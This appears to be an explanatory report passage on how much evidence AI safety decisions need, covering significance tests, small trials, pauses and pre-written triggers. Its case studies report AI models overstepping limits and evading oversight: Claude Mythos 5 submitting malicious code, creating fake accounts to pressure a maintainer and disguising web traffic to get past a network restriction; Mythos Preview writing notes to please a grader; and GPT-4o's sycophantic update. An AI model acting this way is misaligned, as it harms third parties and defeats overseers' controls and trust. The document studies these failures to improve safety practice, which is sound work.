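If the same $500,000 of harm would all occur in the first two months, testing first would cost about $234,000, and the team should withdraw the update at once. Waiting for statistical significance can be especially expensive because the data come from the same failures the team wants to prevent.

A pause is often better than either choice. In the first version of the example, a month of exposure to the update costs an expected $23,000, so pausing it during the test is worthwhile if that costs less. Pausing also cuts off live data, so the test would have to use re-runs or simulated users.

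A team needs less evidence for a reversible action because it can easily correct a mistake, as long as the consequences are reversible too. If customer data leaks while a filter is off, the team can't recover it by switching the filter back on.

### Significance tests and slow learning

In 1983 the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer called the unquestioning use of significance tests in his field a "self-inflicted learning disability". He argued that authorities need reasonable estimates of each safety measure's effect, but that after decades of research they still lacked them for many measures, mainly because conclusive experiments are difficult. When few studies can be conclusive, demanding a conclusion from each one wastes most of the evidence. Hauer preferred to accumulate evidence with likelihoods and present it to decision-makers as Bayesian probabilities.

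Suppose ten teams install the same filter, and each sees four failures before it and two after. Every team gets a one-sided p-value of 0.34 and reports no significant effect. But each result is 1.4 times as likely if the filter halves failures as if it does nothing, and the ten results together are 30 times as likely. The pooled counts, 40 and 20, give p = 0.007. If the teams publish only "not significant", nobody can combine their results.

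Hauer was still making this case decades later. In a letter quoted in the blog post *The harm done by tests of significance* (2015), he agreed that such criticism was like firing lead shot at a battleship.

### Choosing after a very small trial

Economists have worked out decision rules for experiments too small to be conclusive. In *Starting Small*, Christy and Kowalski (2024) consider trials of two to fifty people. They assume that harming someone is worse than failing to help someone, and in their main example each person harmed counts twice as much as each person saved.

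In the smallest trial, one of two people is randomly chosen for treatment, and both survive. The treated person might have lived anyway, or the treatment might have saved them. The untreated person might have been safe either way, or the treatment might have killed them. Together, these possibilities give four explanations. If both people would have lived regardless, this result was certain. Under each of the other three explanations, it had a 50% chance, depending on who got the treatment. If every possible mix of people was equally likely beforehand, there is now a 40% probability that both would have lived regardless, and a 20% probability for each of the other explanations. The expected numbers of people saved and harmed are then equal, and because harm counts double, the Bayesian rule is to withhold the treatment.

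Christy and Kowalski also reanalysed a real trial of high-dose vitamin C in 28 patients with sepsis, which found fewer deaths with the treatment (p = 0.026), though ten larger trials later gave mixed results. The most likely explanation of the original trial's counts is that the treatment would save 21 of the patients and kill the other seven. Those numbers still favour the treatment if each death it causes counts twice as much as each life it saves, but not if each death counts more than three times as much. The same weighing applies to a filter that prevents failures for some clients and causes them for others, so an average improvement isn't enough to decide whether to use it.

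This work builds on research by the economists Charles Manski, Aleksey Tetenov and others. One way to judge a decision rule is by its *maximum regret*, the largest average loss it can cause by picking the worse option. Manski's *empirical success rule* is to choose whichever option did better, whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

Suppose a team runs two versions of an agent 20 times each, and about half the runs fail. If the team follows the empirical success rule and picks the version that failed less often, its average loss is largest when the true difference is about 12 percentage points. It then picks the worse version 23% of the time, for an average loss of 2.7 points. If it instead keeps the old version unless the new one is better at p < 0.05, its average loss is largest when the true improvement is about 23 points. It then misses the improvement 58% of the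 time, for an average loss of 13 points.

That comparison treats the two mistakes as equally bad and assumes that switching takes no money or effort. A stricter standard makes sense if adopting a bad version would do much more damage than missing a good one, but the size of that damage should determine how strict it is.

### What error control prevents

The main defence of significance tests is that people read too much into small numbers of cases. In *Statistical Significance Tests*, Cox (1982) recommends measuring and controlling the chance of a wrong conclusion, partly to guard against overinterpretation. *Error Statistics* (2011) uses probability to measure how reliably a method detects errors, not how strongly anyone should believe a hypothesis.

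False positives are a serious concern for a company that tries many fixes. With twelve failures in total, a useless fix will produce a likelihood ratio of about 2 or more in favour of it having halved the failure rate 19% of the time. If the company adopts every fix that reaches that ratio, it will adopt about four of every 20 useless fixes it tries, and staff will probably have a plausible explanation for why each one worked.

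Priors are also easy to manipulate. In the example of the agent update, a manager who wants to avoid the confirmation step can make the calculation come out against it by claiming a prior of 2% instead of 30%. A test with a fixed error rate is harder to manipulate, provided the team chose it before seeing the data.

A team can use both approaches. Expected loss is the better guide to whether to add a safeguard this week if it takes little time or money. Error rates matter more when the team announces that a kind of fix works, because others may rely on that claim for years. Error rates are also useful for checking how often a standing rule would raise a false alarm.

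### The two versions of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic faced such a decision while training Claude Mythos 5. It had a few early training tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. One way to make such a task was to take an ordinary one, add a legitimate obstacle that made it impossible, and reward the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had hardly any evidence that these tasks would help, and weak evidence that they made the model lazier.

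The version trained without these tasks, which also had the penalties for needless clarifying questions, did slightly worse on alignment tests than the version trained on the tasks. But the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and the scores were close to those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Employees found the version without the tasks much more usable, and Anthropic released it in June 2026.

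According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the released model was slightly weaker than Mythos Preview on alignment and took reckless or destructive actions somewhat more often than Claude Opus 4.8. The card includes a review by Mythos Preview, which had access to internal discussions. According to the review, staff had expected some of the regressions because of decisions made to improve other aspects of the model, and the card did not give the reasons for those decisions. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the card's summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text.

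By early August the public knew of two serious incidents involving Mythos 5. One was the malicious package upload described earlier. In the other, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the rate in that test is about 11% to 35%.

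Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out the boundary tasks was a mistake. It thinks the omission probably contributed to the model's unusually poor alignment, and it no longer believes the tasks were a major cause of laziness.

### The forked-training comparison

The main experimental support for this view is the comparison described earlier, in which Anthropic gave a mid-training copy of Mythos 5 a wider set of boundary tasks. The scores below measure biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, and higher scores are worse.

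| Model | Mean score | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy from midway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
| Same copy, trained further with the wider set of tasks | 2.8 | 2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |

The released model also improved by 1.1 points after the midway point, so the tasks can account for at most 1.3 points of the 2.4-point improvement. With only one training run on each side, even those 1.3 points could be ordinary variation between runs. Anthropic had also built the scenarios to draw out biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other released models, which may have made the new copy look better by comparison.

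The experiment also tested a wider set of tasks than the few early ones Anthropic had left out. It is therefore fairly good evidence that such training can reduce biased reasoning, but weaker evidence that the original tasks would have done so. It provides no direct evidence that the unreleased version would have behaved better in the incidents.

### What Anthropic could have known in June

A difference within run-to-run variation can still be some evidence that one version is less safe. As an invented example, suppose the gap between the two versions was one standard deviation of the usual difference between runs, and that leaving out useful tasks would typically cause a gap of that size. That gap would be 1.65 times as likely if the omission did harm as if it did nothing. Starting from even odds, the probability of harm would be 62%, although the one-sided p-value would be 0.16.

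Anthropic's evidence that the tasks caused laziness was weak too. The company seems to have given it more weight than the equally uncertain evidence of a regression, perhaps because its employees could notice the difference in usability every day, while any harm would be rare and come later.

However, the company could hardly have predicted such severe incidents from its test scores. It was not closely tracking biased reasoning at the time. When it later did, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and Mythos Preview about 2.4, a much clearer gap than in the earlier tests. Repeating those earlier tests might have confirmed a small regression without revealing this problem.

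A few individual cases were more informative. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5 disguising the destination of its web traffic to get past a network restriction. The model wrote in its reasoning that this could count as evading security controls. Attempts to get around restrictions made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, so they would barely affect an average score.

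One such case could have justified checking that every test environment was really cut off from the internet, though it can't show which version to release. The check would have taken little effort and been useful for either version. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the four incidents in its own tests. With much more effort, it could also have trained a third version with both the boundary tasks and the penalties for needless questions, to see whether the gain in usability required leaving out the tasks.

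### Stopping before the explanation is clear

Anthropic acted much faster once it suspected real break-ins. It began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding only that a model might have reached the internet in some of them. It identified three incidents the next day and then paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

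The company also set conditions for restarting. Outside testers had to commit to checking the isolation of a test environment before each evaluation, confirming that the task was solvable, telling the model what was off limits and monitoring runs in real time. Some training environments were still paused at the end of August, awaiting manual review.

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had decided to stop its attack, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. By September it had revised this explanation, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on their statements about what they believed. Re-runs suggested that the newest model had stopped mainly by luck.

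The pause was right under either explanation, because it required only a reasonable suspicion that other tests were also connected to the internet. The company needed weeks of experiments to understand the models' behaviour, and waiting for the results would have left the tests running.

AISI also improved its security, isolation and monitoring while the cause was still uncertain, alongside an investigation of the model's behaviour (AISI, 2026). The report on that investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recommends treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In the experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

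Small failures in a company's own procedures can justify action too. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, a sign that it was trying to please a grader. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments responsible. Anthropic also accidentally trained models on their written reasoning more than once, a mistake that can teach models to hide what they are doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the company should treat these mistakes as evidence of unreliable processes and fix those processes while failures still do little harm.

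### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' doubts against favourable results from many users. An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company launched the update because users in the trial liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on the 27th and began a full rollback on the 28th.

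The user trial had far more participants than the testers' review, but it could hardly have detected this problem. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model was at least as likely to get good ratings as a sound one. Good ratings were therefore no evidence against sycophancy, and more users would not have helped. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving the metrics more weight than the testers' judgment.

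The AI newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic to OpenAI, pointing out that developers check hundreds of signals before a release, that odd models are common and that relying on impressions feels risky. Suppose testers have vague doubts about 80% of harmful updates and 40% of harmless ones. If one update in ten is harmful, their doubts raise the probability of harm from 10% to only 18%. Abandoning every such update would be wasteful, but an 18% chance of harm easily justifies spending a few days finding out what bothered the testers and testing for it.

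### One case and a few clean months

How much evidence a decision needs depends mainly on what happens if it is wrong.

| Decision | Evidence that can be enough |
| --- | --- |
| Pause a test or rollout | One credible case, even before anyone has confirmed it |
| Search for similar cases | One credible case |
| Add a cheap, reversible safeguard | One case with a plausible route to serious harm |
| Withdraw a product or retrain a model | One severe case that re-runs reproduce, or several independent cases |
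| Announce a lower failure rate | A fair comparison with known exposure, and an interval that excludes no change |
| Remove a safeguard | Evidence about what happens without it |

A few months without a severe failure do not meet either of the last two standards. If severe failures used to occur once every two months on average, three months without one would follow a useless fix 22% of the time. Waymo had even less evidence when it expressed confidence in its school-bus update after only a few school days.

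Clean months are an especially poor reason to remove a safeguard, because a working safeguard produces them even when the danger remains. If the danger remains and the safeguard stops 90% of those failures, the chance of three clean months is 86%, compared with 100% if the danger has gone. Three clean months therefore multiply the odds that the danger has gone by only 1.16, which raises a 50% probability to 54%.

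The team will learn more from what the safeguard blocks. If a monitor has stopped 40 real break-in attempts in three months, the company still needs it. If it has blocked nothing but still catches test attempts planted by the team, the danger may have passed. The team can then try the system without the monitor in an isolated environment.

### Overreaction and alarm fatigue

A company that adds a safeguard after every incident may end up with dozens that overlap. In the agent update example, the confirmation step leaves an expected loss of $46,000, so a second safeguard against the same failures is not worth $60,000, though it might have been without the first. Teams should compare each new safeguard with the protection they already have, and set a date to review what it has blocked and who it has hindered.

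Pauses also carry safety risks. Developers use cybersecurity evaluations to decide which protections a model needs, so a long pause may leave them knowing less about a model they are about to release. This is a good reason to set the conditions for restarting when the pause begins.

People can also learn to ignore frequent alarms. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. This is more likely when failures are rare, because most flags can then be false even if the monitor is good. If one session in 1,000 contains a serious failure, and a monitor flags 90% of those sessions and 1% of the others, only 8% of its flags are correct, and a reviewer who dismisses every flag will be right 92% of the time.

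Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise. A team can also have a second person check a random sample of dismissed flags, and require two people to agree before dismissing a severe flag.

A team can fairly require much less evidence to add a safeguard than to remove it when wrongly omitting it would cost far more than wrongly adding it. Wrongly adding the confirmation step wastes $20,000, while wrongly omitting it allows $400,000 of preventable harm. If a safeguard can itself do serious harm, the team also needs good evidence before adding it. For example, a filter that ends every conversation about suicide could cut off people who were about to get help.

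### Writing triggers in advance

A worrying case is harder to judge fairly when a launch is a week away. A team can reduce this pressure by writing *triggers* beforehand. Each trigger specifies the event, the period it covers, the response and its deadline, who can overrule the response, and what has to happen before normal work resumes. The examples below use invented thresholds.

| Event | Response | Condition for resuming |
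| --- | --- | --- |
| A test run reaches a system outside its permitted network | Stop all tests in that environment the same day and search for similar cases | Someone has verified the isolation and finished the search |
| An agent that averages two failures a month has four or more | Read every case and search the logs within a week | The team has found the cause or ruled out a change in detection |
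| Two of ten testers independently report the same concern | Delay the launch for up to a week | A test aimed at that concern finds no serious problem |

The team should calculate how often each trigger would misfire. If failures are independent and still average two a month, the second trigger will go off in 14% of months. If the average doubles, it will go off in 57% of months. One false alarm about every seven months is reasonable for a trigger that starts a search of the logs, but too many for one that leads to withdrawing a product.

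The same check works for the third trigger. If each tester independently raises the concern for 10% of sound models and 30% of harmful ones, the trigger will delay 26% of sound models and 85% of harmful ones. OpenAI has committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when user trials look good. To make that commitment a usable trigger, it would also have to set how many testers must object and who decides.

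In a choice like that between the two versions of Mythos 5, the trigger could be the removal of any safety training. The company would release the new version only if its tests ruled out a regression larger than an agreed limit. With one run of each version and a difference within the usual variation, the tests probably could not have ruled that out, so the boundary tasks would have stayed in training by default. The company would then have had to give up some usability or pay for more training runs, and it should consider both when it sets the limit.
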